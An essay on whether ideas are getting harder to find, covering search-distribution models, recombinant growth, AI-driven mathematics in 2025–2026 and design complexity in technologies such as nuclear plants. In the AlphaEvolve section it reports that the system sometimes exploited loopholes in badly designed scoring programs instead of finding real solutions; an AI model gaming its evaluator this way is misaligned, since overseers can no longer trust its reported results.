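Someone also has to pay for a search that keeps getting more expensive. In Kortum's model, a growing population buys more of every product, so the value of a patent rises as fast as the cost of finding one. If the population and its skills stop growing, eventually nobody chooses to do research. Progress then ends, even though the distribution of techniques has no maximum and better ones remain to be found. Kortum left out any help that one discovery gives to the next, but he described this as a simplification rather than a belief about the world.

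### What extra effort buys

The tail of a distribution contains the rare, outstanding ideas, and its shape determines how much a bigger search helps. The table gives the expected best result for three shapes.

| Distribution of quality | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 1 million draws | Effect of ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a = 2 (multiples of the mean) | 2.8 | 8.9 | 28 | 886 | Multiplies the best by about 3.2 |
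| Exponential (multiples of the mean) | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 14.4 | Adds about 2.3 |
| Uniform (share of the maximum) | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | Closes about nine-tenths of the remaining gap |

Records arrive equally often in all three cases but differ in size. With this power law, a new record is on average twice as good as the old one. With an exponential tail, it exceeds the old one on average by a fixed amount, equal to the mean of the distribution, which is why the figures in the exponential row are also the expected numbers of records. With a uniform distribution, where every quality up to a maximum is equally likely, a new record closes on average half of the remaining gap to the maximum.

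If a team tests ten designs a year and the distribution of their quality has an exponential tail, its best design after the first year is, on average, 2.9 times as good as the mean. Raising the best by another 2.3 times the mean takes nine more years, and the same gain after that takes 90. Once the best reaches 5.2 times the mean, one further test raises it by an average of only 0.0055 times the mean, and at 7.5 the average gain is a tenth of that. Evenson and Kislev point out that the expected benefit of a test must eventually fall below its cost. Applied research then stops, and the technology stagnates unless basic science provides a better distribution to search. If basic science improves the distribution at a steady rate and the amount of testing stays constant, the technology eventually improves at that same rate.

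The uniform row shows a search approaching a ceiling. Going from 10 draws to 100 raises the best draw by 0.08, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by less than 0.01. But the remaining gap shrinks by about the same proportion each time, as it did for the machine whose losses kept halving.

A search can also appear to stall well short of the maximum. Suppose only one design in 10,000 comes within 1% of the maximum, instead of one in 100 as in the uniform case. If the share of designs within a distance d of the maximum is d², the expected best after 10, 100 and 1,000 draws is 0.73, 0.91 and 0.97. An engineer who looked only at the shrinking gains might mistake 0.97 for the maximum. Researchers need to know the size of the improvements to distinguish this case from the uniform one, because the expected number of improvements is the same in both.

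### The idea production function

Growth economists usually summarise all this in one equation:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, as before, and S is the effective number of researchers.
- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) measures how much is gained by having more researchers at work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If λ is 0.5, they produce only 1.4 times as much, for example because some of them duplicate one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
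- β (beta) is again the rate at which further progress gets harder. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that a given effort produces. If β is 0, research productivity stays constant.

If the distribution of ideas has a power-law tail with exponent a, this equation follows with β = a. After K ideas, the best one, A, is proportional to K^(1/a), so K is proportional to A^a. The next idea has about a 1/K chance of setting a record, and each record raises A by the same percentage on average. Growth per idea is therefore proportional to 1/K, and so to A^(−a).

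With an exponential tail, β rises from about 4 when the best is 2.9 times the mean to about 8.5 when the best is 7.5 times the mean. If there is a ceiling, β increases without limit as the best approaches it. An estimate of β from past progress is therefore reliable for the future only if the tail keeps the same shape. In lecture slides from 2023, Jones sketches several ways the relationship might change, including waves of progress from new general-purpose technologies and a future in which people run out of ideas.

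When effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. If λ is 1 and β is 2, research effort that grows by 4% a year sustains technological growth of 2% a year. If effort then stays fixed, growth falls to 1% after 25 years and 0.5% after 75, by which time A has doubled. A keeps rising forever, but ever more slowly. If the number of researchers instead shrinks by 1% a year, A levels off at about 2.2 times its starting level, according to a formula in Jones's slides, even though the equation sets no upper limit on A.

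λ and β are hard to separate in practice. The figures for computer chips gave a β of 0.2 assuming that λ is 1. If λ is really 0.5, the same figures give a β of 0.1, and half of what looked like increasing difficulty is duplicated effort.

Many economists use "fishing out" in a narrower sense. They often write φ (phi) for 1 − β, which measures how the existing level of technology affects the absolute gain from research, rather than the percentage gain. They speak of fishing out only when φ is negative, so that β is above 1. When φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later absolute gains easier, which they call "standing on shoulders". By Bloom and colleagues' estimates, the US economy, with a β above 3, shows fishing out in this sense, but chips do not.

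In *Are ideas being fished out?*, Klüppel and Knott (2023) conclude that ideas are not being fished out, because they found that knowledge production in US firms rises with the stock of existing knowledge. This is good evidence against fishing out in the narrow sense, at least within firms. It doesn't settle whether percentage growth gets harder, because φ can be positive but less than 1. Research productivity also kept declining after they allowed for knowledge and research labour, so something else was probably contributing.

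### Combining old ideas

In Kortum's model, researchers search a pool of ideas that never changes. Real inventors often combine existing ideas, so each discovery adds to what they can try next. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compares this to an agricultural station that breeds new plants by crossing old ones. He argues that growth is limited less by the ability to generate ideas than by the ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones.

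Jones combines this argument with Kortum's model. He imagines a cookbook containing every recipe that N ingredients can make. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or left out, so there are 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients give about a thousand recipes, 20 give a million and 40 give a trillion. If recipe quality has an exponential tail, the best recipe is about 7.5, 14.4 and 28.3 times as good as the average one, respectively. Doubling the ingredients therefore roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe. The growing number of combinations offsets the fishing out of good ideas, so if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, technology eventually does too.

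Whether it does so depends again on the tail:

| Tail | How the best recipe improves with N | Result when N grows by a steady percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | Exponentially | Growth keeps accelerating |
| Exponential | In proportion to N | Steady percentage growth |
| Normal (the bell curve) | With the square root of N | Steady percentage growth, at half the rate |
| Gompertz, a thinner tail used to model human lifespans | With the logarithm of N | Equal absolute gains, so percentage growth falls |
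| Uniform | Towards a fixed maximum | Progress stops at the ceiling |

Researchers also have to judge the recipes. If a million people each tested one a day, they would need about 3,000 years to test the trillion recipes that 40 ingredients allow. If each researcher can test only a fixed number, the number of draws grows with the workforce, as in Kortum's model, and an exponential tail no longer gives steady percentage growth. Jones replies that people can dismiss most combinations at a glance. He quotes a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, that most of them are "like chicken ice cream", and notes that chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining every line of play. His reply is plausible for food, but less so for drugs or alloys, where a bad combination can look much like a good one until someone tests it.

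Jones also treats every recipe as an independent draw, but two recipes that share 39 of their 40 ingredients are likely to be about equally good. A trillion recipes may therefore amount to far fewer than a trillion independent draws. He expects his result to hold if this similarity in quality fades quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients, but he leaves the question open.

Even with recombination, a fixed number of researchers can't sustain growth. In Jones's model, the number of ingredients grows at a steady percentage rate only because the population, and with it the number of researchers, keeps growing. A constant number of researchers could produce constant percentage growth only if the distribution had a much thicker tail than even a power law. Jones presents that case as a mathematical illustration, not a realistic account of growth.

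Patent counts give some support to Jones's version over Kortum's. In Kortum's version, with a power-law tail and a fixed pool of ideas, steady growth needs a constant number of improvements each year. It needs a rising number in Jones's version, because with a thin tail and recombination each improvement is proportionally smaller than the last. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, consistent with Kortum's version, but 186,000 in 2019. Changes in patent law may explain part of the increase, so Jones also looks at breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Their yearly number rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, though it barely changed between 1950 and 1980.

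Inventors seem to have relied more on combination as entirely new technologies became scarcer. In a study of US patents since 1790, summarised by the Santa Fe Institute, Youn and colleagues found that the stock of basic technologies grew exponentially until about 1870 and then more slowly. By then there were enough of them for inventors to keep up the pace of invention by combining them. Other patent research that Jones cites found that the share of patents based on a new combination rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to more than 75% in recent decades. Clancy's finding that new connections have become less common could also be true, because an inventor can combine three technologies for the first time even if every pair among them has been combined before.

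## Whether a better searcher can reopen an exhausted field

Fishing out makes discoveries rarer for researchers who keep searching in the same way. People disagree about whether it would slow a much better searcher as much. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research could not escape it. He disputes the prediction that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

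Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish caught live in the shallows and bite readily, but those that remain are shrewder and live deeper, so each catch takes longer. As evidence he cites the falling number of new drugs per research dollar, the 18-fold fall in research productivity for computer chips, and a similar decline in farming. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so yield growth per dollar fell by roughly half. Thorstad thinks this happened because earlier researchers had already found the easier improvements, not because later ones were lazy or badly educated.

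He concludes that fishing out is "a feature of problems, not agents", so using AI systems as researchers cannot remove it. He sees only a "sliver of truth" in the opposite view, because part of the decline comes from how much researchers must learn before they can contribute, and AI systems are good at handling large stocks of knowledge.

### Difficulty depends on the searcher

The opposite view is that an idea's difficulty depends on the searcher's tools and knowledge. A person fishing a pond with a rod catches the shallow fish first, then catches steadily less. Someone who then arrives with a boat and a deep net will do well there for a while.

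The sugarcane breeders of Barbados had a similar revival when they began to choose the parents deliberately instead of crossing plants at random.

Thorstad is right that any one searcher's success rate eventually falls. But a new searcher may start with a higher rate than the old one ended with, because what is left may include a lot that the old searcher found hard and the new one finds easy.

Thorstad anticipates part of this objection in a footnote. He treats the advantages of AI systems, such as better memory and faster learning, as extra research input, whereas diminishing productivity concerns how much a fixed amount of input achieves. An AI system that does the work of a thousand people therefore counts as a thousand researchers, and ideas are as hard to find as ever. This is consistent, but it leaves open how many researchers a better searcher counts as, and that number can be very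 large.

### Four ways to search better

Suppose a team is looking for a better battery material. It could improve its search in four ways.

- It can make more draws, by opening nine more laboratories and testing ten times as many materials.
- It can make faster draws, by cutting a ten-day test to one day.
- It can make better proposals, so that the average material is better before anyone tests it.
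- It can judge the candidates more accurately, so that the material it picks is more often the best one.

Only better proposals and better judgement make the team a smarter designer rather than just a busier one. The next table compares the first three improvements for a team with a budget of 1,000 draws. It assumes that quality has an exponential tail, so very good ideas are rare but quality has no maximum, and that the team can recognise the best material.

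| Search | Expected best (multiples of the original average) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 draws | 7.5 |
| Ten times as many draws | 9.8 |
| Draws ten times as fast | 7.5, in a tenth of the time |
| Proposals twice as good on average | 15.0 |

To reach 15.0 without better proposals, the team would need about 1.8 million draws. Writing N for that number, and using the formula for the expected best of many draws:

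ln N + 0.58 = 2 × (ln 1,000 + 0.58)

N ≈ 1.8 × 1,000² = 1.8 million

Doubling the quality of proposals is therefore worth a little more than squaring the number of draws, and it is worth more the longer the search has gone on. For a team with ten draws, it is equivalent to making about 20 times as many, and for a team with 1,000, about 1,800 times as many.

This result depends on the tail of the quality distribution. If the tail follows a power law with exponent 2, extra draws help much more, and doubling the quality of proposals has the same effect as only four times as many draws. If quality is uniform up to a maximum, halving the typical shortfall from that maximum has the same effect as only twice as many draws.

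The result also depends on what "twice as good" means. The calculation assumes that the team's rare brilliant proposals improve in the same proportion as its ordinary ones. If every proposal instead improves by a fixed amount equal to the original average, the average still doubles, but the expected best rises only from 7.5 to 8.5. The team could have achieved that with about 2,700 draws and no improvement in its proposals. An AI system that reliably avoids bad ideas may therefore add much less than one whose best ideas are better.

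Searching faster brings the same discoveries sooner, but only if the slowest step in the search speeds up. A plant breeder who can think of a new cross in a second still has to wait a season to see it grow.

By the same arithmetic, a better searcher can reopen an old field, but only for a while. If the old team's best material after 1,000 draws is 7.5 times the original average, its next draw has about a one in 1,800 chance of beating that. A team whose proposals are twice as good has about a one in 42 chance, and can expect to match the old team's best in about 24 draws. But after 1,000 draws of its own, when its best has reached 15 times the original average, its chance of another record has also fallen to about one in 1,800.

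### Judging candidates in drug discovery

Better judgement matters most when tests are unreliable. Drug companies can't try every candidate on patients, so they first test them on cells, animals or isolated proteins and develop the ones that do best. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, modelled this as a search for rare successes among many failures. They measured the quality of a test by the correlation between its results and the results in patients, which is 1 if the test's ranking of candidates is perfect and 0 if it is no better than chance.

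They found that raising the correlation by 0.1 can be worth as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. Many people in the industry would regard such a small change as unimportant or be unable to detect it.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that test scores and clinical results both follow the bell curve, and that the company develops only the candidate with the highest score. Then, on average:

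clinical result = correlation × highest score

Both are measured in standard deviations above the average candidate. The expected highest score is 3.24 among 1,000 candidates, 3.85 among 10,000 and 4.38 among 100,000. It rises slowly because extreme scores are rare. The table gives the expected clinical result of the chosen drug.

| Correlation | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
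|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |

With 1,000 candidates, raising the test's correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 helps almost as much as testing 100 times as many candidates, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing ten times as many. A small improvement therefore matters most when the test is poor. A perfect test would find a better drug among ten candidates than a test with a correlation of 0.3 would find among a million.

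The cost of new drugs rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Over the same period, many research technologies became hundreds, thousands or even billions of times cheaper, according to Medical Xpress' *Drug development crisis linked to bad technology choices, experts argue* (2016). One explanation, which Scannell and Bosley suggest, is that good tests tend to become redundant because they lead to good treatments. Researchers then move on to diseases that have no such test, so the tests still in use are worse on average. If so, drug companies have been using up good tests as well as good drugs.

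The idea is plausible but hard to check, because nobody knows how well a test predicts results in patients until many drugs have succeeded or failed. A smarter designer might notice patterns in old trials that people had missed, but it would still need new trials to confirm that a new test works.

### AlphaEvolve's 67 problems

The effect of a better searcher is easier to see in mathematics because no physical law limits what anyone can prove. Mathematicians have also worked on some open problems for decades or longer, so they have presumably tried the obvious approaches.

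Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Most of them asked for an object that is extreme in some way, such as the tightest packing of a set of shapes. AlphaEvolve works in a loop:

1. A language model rewrites some of the better programs from the previous round. Each program is a method of searching for the object.
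2. Each new program runs for a fixed time, and a scoring program measures the best object it finds.
3. The programs with the highest scores go into the next round.

AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most.

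Georgiev and colleagues believe that AlphaEvolve is best at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics, but that nobody had found because it takes time and effort to hit on the right combination of standard ideas. Many of these problems were therefore unfinished rather than exhausted. They think AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight, and suggest that mathematicians might one day label some problems "AlphaEvolve-hard", which would describe their difficulty for one particular searcher.

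The experiments also tested some of the four improvements separately. On one problem, running 20 copies of the search at once beat the existing record much sooner than running two, but took more calls to the language model in total.

On the same problem, an expensive language model needed about half as many calls as a cheap one because its proposals were better, and this advantage tended to be larger on harder problems. The expensive model cost 15 to 30 times as much per word, however, so the cheapest way to beat the record was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars. But on a harder problem about patterns of points called Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

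The scoring program also mattered a great deal. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touched one another. A score that counted touching cylinders would have given no credit for a near miss, so the researchers used one based on the distances between cylinders, and the search went faster. Badly designed scoring programs had loopholes, and AlphaEvolve sometimes found those instead of real solutions.

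A hint could make as much difference as a better model. In another version of the Nikodym problem, AlphaEvolve had settled on constructions well short of the best known. After the researchers told it how good a construction was possible, but not how to build one, it eventually found several that good. Open problems are hard partly because nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

### The proofs of 2026

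The next year's results were much stronger. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372, the model solved 63% completely and proved special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within days.

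The average result took only the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at 100 to 1,000 dollars. Most of the results came from one prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's (2026) Engadget report, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. People had spent years on some of these problems, so the short runs suggest that the model was making better proposals or judging them better. This isn't conclusive, because an agent can try and reject many approaches in three hours, and OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Quantity did play a part in earlier results, for which OpenAI had used swarms of 10,000 agents.

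One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Many scheduling and planning problems are too hard to solve exactly, so programmers settle for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that for a range of such problems, even slightly beating a standard method of approximation is as hard as solving the problem exactly. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse*. She found the paper almost unreadable and wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones people had been using. She still suspected there was a proof based on a more natural code.

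If she is right, people and the AI model were searching different parts of the design space, and problems that are hard for one may be easy for the other. Another problem in the same release supports this. Aaronson and a colleague had asked in 2007 whether a certain kind of quantum computation is always possible. The model proved that it is, though most experts had expected the opposite. Researchers can spend years failing to prove a false statement, but that doesn't show how hard the true statement is to prove.

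Some of the advances came from combining existing methods. If the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is true, the number of primes up to n differs from its predicted value by not much more than the square root of n. In October OpenAI's model proved a weaker limit of roughly n^(7/8). For n = 10^24, the weaker limit allows an error of about 10^21, and the Riemann hypothesis about 10^12. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Still, nobody had done this before, and it took far more computing than the typical result.

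Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the full hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by the end of the year. People who knew the field well had underestimated what could already be proved.

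Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft of a rival proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who were still working through it in late November. If his proof is correct, a human proved the hypothesis first without AI, and it is not an example of a problem that only a better searcher could solve.

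*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 mathematical problems that were open at the start of 2026 and solved by September. The solvers of 55 of them credited an AI system with the key mathematics. The share rose from 14 of 34 in the first half of the year to 41 of 76 in the following three months. These figures do not measure AI's share of all mathematics, because the researchers looked for solutions partly in public releases of AI results.

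Yao and colleagues also gave 40 of the solved problems to seven AI agents without internet access. The best agent solved seven. With web access, agents solved up to 27, but nearly always after finding the published solution. The agents had a fixed budget, and OpenAI's October results came from a stronger model that it had not released. The headline results therefore don't show that any good AI system can reopen a field on demand.

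### Cheap checking

Mathematics suits AI search unusually well because checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean. He announced it on a Friday, and by Saturday a group of independent mathematicians had verified every step with several different checking programs. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, but that can be quick when the statement is short, as with the nine-line statement of October's weaker result on the primes.

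In Scannell and Bosley's terms, Lean is a test with a correlation of 1, so a searcher gets the full benefit of making more or better proposals, and thousands of wrong proofs do no harm. A drug company whose test has a correlation of 0.3 gets only three-tenths of the benefit from screening more candidates, and each failure in patients is slow and expensive.

Better proposals are still useful when tests are poor. If every candidate drug improves by one standard deviation, so does the one the company picks, even if its test is bad. The difficulty is learning to make them. An AI system can attempt a proof, have a computer check it and try again within minutes, while a designer of drugs or solar panels may wait years to find out whether an idea was good.

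Checking that a proof is correct is also much easier than understanding it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to turn the Lean code into a readable proof passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. For anyone who wants explanations as well as answers, progress now depends on how fast people can read.

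### Diminishing returns for the better searcher

OpenAI's model left more than 3,600 of its 4,000 problems unsolved. It would probably solve a smaller share of those on a second attempt, because it has already solved the ones it found easiest. This is the same fishing-out effect, although the problems that are easy for the model differ from those that were easy for earlier searchers.

Sometimes a search reaches a limit that no better searcher can pass. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the method taught in schools. Since the late 1960s, mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37 in ever smaller steps, and many of them expected it to reach 2. In October, OpenAI's model lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, by a completely different approach. OpenAI followed on 24 November with an AI proof that 9/4 is the lowest exponent possible (Aaronson 2026, *HOLY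 SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). A more capable searcher could still reduce the number of steps, but only by a constant factor.

Aaronson had not expected a proof of that kind to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. The day before the matrix result, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. The conjecture concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute the permanent of an n-by-n matrix. Both proofs show that this number grows faster than any fixed power of n, but Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that the best known method needs about 2^n operations, far more than either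 proof shows to be necessary.

The failure so far to settle P versus NP is weak evidence about how hard it is, since the Riemann hypothesis was also still unsettled in October. It is also weak evidence for Thorstad's broader argument, which concerns long runs of progress. He accepts that diminishing productivity may not matter much for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, but he claims that even a slow decline becomes severe when it compounds over many rounds of improvement. A searcher that improves once gets one new run of discoveries. To sustain steady percentage growth with an exponential tail and a fixed number of draws each year, its proposals must keep improving at about the same percentage rate.

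## Rising complexity of systems and of knowledge

Progress can slow even when good ideas remain and no physical limit is near, because an improved part may not fit the rest of the system. For example, efficient electric motors are a poor fit for a gas-fed ammonia plant because they leave the furnace's steam unused. Design complexity is the degree to which changing one part of a system forces changes in others. It is high in an ammonia plant and low in a desk lamp, where a new bulb works with the old switch and shade.

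Growing knowledge can also slow progress. If researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, each idea takes longer to reach, even if good ideas are no rarer than before.

### A model of linked parts

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model a technology as a collection of parts, each with its own cost. A "part" can also be a step in a factory process, such as moving a box across a room, which a forklift truck might do until someone installs a conveyor belt. Changing any part affects the costs of d parts, counting the part itself. Improvement happens by trial and error:

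1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find all the parts that a change to it would affect.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Add up the new costs. If the total is lower than before, keep all the changes. Otherwise, put everything back.

The slowdown comes from step 4. Suppose a new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and every part has already come down to 0.1. If the parts are independent, a new draw has a one in ten chance of being an improvement. If each change affects five parts, the five new costs must add up to less than 0.5. Some can rise if others fall by more, but the chance is still only about one in 3,840:

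chance of success = (current total cost of the affected parts)^d / (1 × 2 × … × d) = 0.5^5 / 120

Once every cost has halved to 0.05, the chance of success is one in 20 for independent parts and about one in 123,000 for parts linked in fives. Success has become half as likely for the independent parts and 32 times less likely for the linked ones. The random draws come from the same distribution throughout, so nothing has run out, and costs can fall arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no limit to improvement.

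McNerney and colleagues derive the average path of the total cost from one equation:

change in cost per attempt = −K × cost^(γd + 1)

K is a constant, and γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. It equals 1 when all costs are equally likely, as in the example, and is higher when low costs are rarer. The chance of success shrinks in proportion to cost^(γd), and each success lowers the cost by a roughly constant percentage, which accounts for the extra 1 in the exponent. After many attempts, the solution is a power law:

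cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

With γ set to 1, it gives these results:

| Parts affected by each change (d) | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Total attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent parts) | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 29% | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 5 | 13% | 32 times as many |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times as many |

Manufacturers' costs often fall by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which would fit a γd of roughly 3. This supports the model only weakly, because the number of units made is a crude measure of the number of improvements tried.

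The exponent depends on how the parts are linked, not on how many there are. A machine with more parts takes longer to start improving quickly, but in the long run a machine with a thousand parts can improve as fast as one with ten if each change affects equally few parts.

The model also gives a new interpretation of β, the rate at which further progress gets harder, as the product γd. If the level of technology, A, is 1 divided by the cost, then dividing both sides of the equation by the cost shows that the percentage improvement per attempt is proportional to A^(−γd). A technology whose parts are independent but very hard to improve (γ = 5, d = 1) therefore slows as much as one whose parts are easy to improve but linked in fives (γ = 1, d = 5).

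### Bottlenecks

In most real machines, some parts have many links and others have few. Engineers can improve a part by changing it directly or by changing another part that affects it, and the easiest route is the change that affects the fewest parts. In the long run, the pace of the whole technology depends on the bottleneck, which is the part whose easiest route affects the most parts. That number of parts replaces d in the power law.

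In one simulation, McNerney and colleagues modeled a technology with seven parts. Six could improve through changes that affected no more than two parts, but the seventh needed a change that affected four. As the others got cheaper, the seventh came to account for most of the total cost, and in the long run each doubling of attempts cut the cost by 16% instead of 29%. The cost also fell in rare, large steps, because most attempts to improve the seventh part failed and each success removed a large share of the remaining cost. Technologies with several equally slow parts improve more smoothly, because their steps average out. A long period without improvement may therefore mean that a single part is holding back the whole technology.

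The model leaves out most of what engineers know. In it, they try changes at random, learn nothing from past attempts and never alter the links. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge this and say an intelligent designer should do better.

### Evidence from 27 technologies

Some technologies improve by 3% a year and others by 65%. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) attributes the variation to how performance changes with size and to the number of links between parts. Doubling the size of a blast furnace, for instance, cuts its cost by about 40%. In the paper's model, the stock of usable ideas grows exponentially, and a technology's yearly rate of improvement is inversely proportional to its number of links. The model of McNerney and colleagues gives the same result if the number of attempts grows at a steady rate. With γ at 1 and attempts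 growing by 10% a year, costs fall by nearly 10% a year when parts are independent and by about 2% when each change affects five parts.

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, used patents to test this. The natural test would be to ask engineers which parts of each technology affect which others, but Basnet and Magee found this information for only one technology whose rate of improvement was known. They read 60 patents closely for descriptions of one part or function interfering with another, and chose six words that tended to accompany such descriptions: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "failure", "disadvantage" and "overcome". A patent for a capacitor, for example, explains how to prevent liquid from leaking out and damaging the components around it. They then counted these words in about 100 of the most-cited patents for each of 27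 technologies.

Technologies whose patents used the words less often did tend to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so this measure accounts for about 31% of the variation in the rate. Aircraft, electric power transmission and flywheels had the highest counts, and CT scanners, superconductors and MRI machines had some of the lowest. When Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation on 20 random selections of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

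This is decent evidence that something about the slow technologies hinders improvement, but weaker evidence that links between parts are responsible. Inventors also write about failures and disadvantages that have nothing to do with links. In the patents that Basnet and Magee read, "fail" indicated an interaction only 72% of the time. A technology close to a physical limit might also have patents that mention many obstacles, and repeating the calculation on random subsets can't rule that out. Lack of research effort is a less likely explanation, because *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* found no support for the idea that fields with more effort improve faster, though its measures of effort may have been poor.

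Physics also gives us reason to expect more links between parts in some machines than in others. Basnet and Magee describe an argument by the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power, such as engines. A chip needs very little power to process information, so its designers can make each part draw almost no power from the one before it, which lets them change one without disturbing the other. In a machine that transmits power, engineers have to match each part to its neighbour or waste much of the energy. High power also causes side effects such as heat and vibration, and limits on weight and space lead designers to make one part do several jobs.

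### US nuclear power plants

Nuclear power is the standard example of a technology that became more complex and more expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined the construction costs, excluding interest, of 107 American plants. The cost per unit of capacity more than doubled with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity, whereas planners usually assume it will fall by 1–10%. Costs also rose within each of the four most common standard designs, and for three of the four the first plant was the cheapest, so the increase was not caused by mixing different designs.

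In the model of McNerney and colleagues, links between a technology's parts can slow the fall in costs but can never make costs rise, because engineers reject any change that raises the total. Something else must therefore have raised the cost of building nuclear plants in the United States.

Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary site buildings accounted for 72% of the increase in the cost of building a plant with the same type of Westinghouse reactor. A government database from the time lists among the causes a growing number of safety rules, repeated design changes in response to them, and the resulting rework. Productivity on site also fell sharply. In interviews at the time, skilled workers reported that they could do nothing useful for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of missing tools and materials, overcrowded work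 areas and scheduling conflicts between crews.

To separate the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Until 1987 the design stayed the same, and the cost rose mainly because workers installed steel and concrete more slowly. Most of the increase came later, when Westinghouse introduced a design that uses natural air flow to cool the reactor in an emergency, with less need for operators to intervene.

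This redesign shows how changing one part of a system can force changes to others. To let air circulate, engineers had to separate the steel shell from the concrete around it. The two layers had supported each other, and now each had to withstand the forces on it without the other's support. The steel shell became five times as thick, which contributed more to the cost increase of that period than anything else. The new design also allowed cheaper steel and faster installation, but the savings did not offset the cost of the extra material.

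Over the whole period, Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase to research and development, which includes the redesign, and another 30% to safety staff and inspections interrupting the work. Most of the remaining 40% came from declines in on-site performance that safety rules did not directly require, for reasons such as low morale and poor supply of materials. These shares are rough because the researchers had to use their own engineering knowledge to assign each change to a cause. They also cover a building that accounted for only 3–4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987, and the analysis does not measure the links between the plant's parts.

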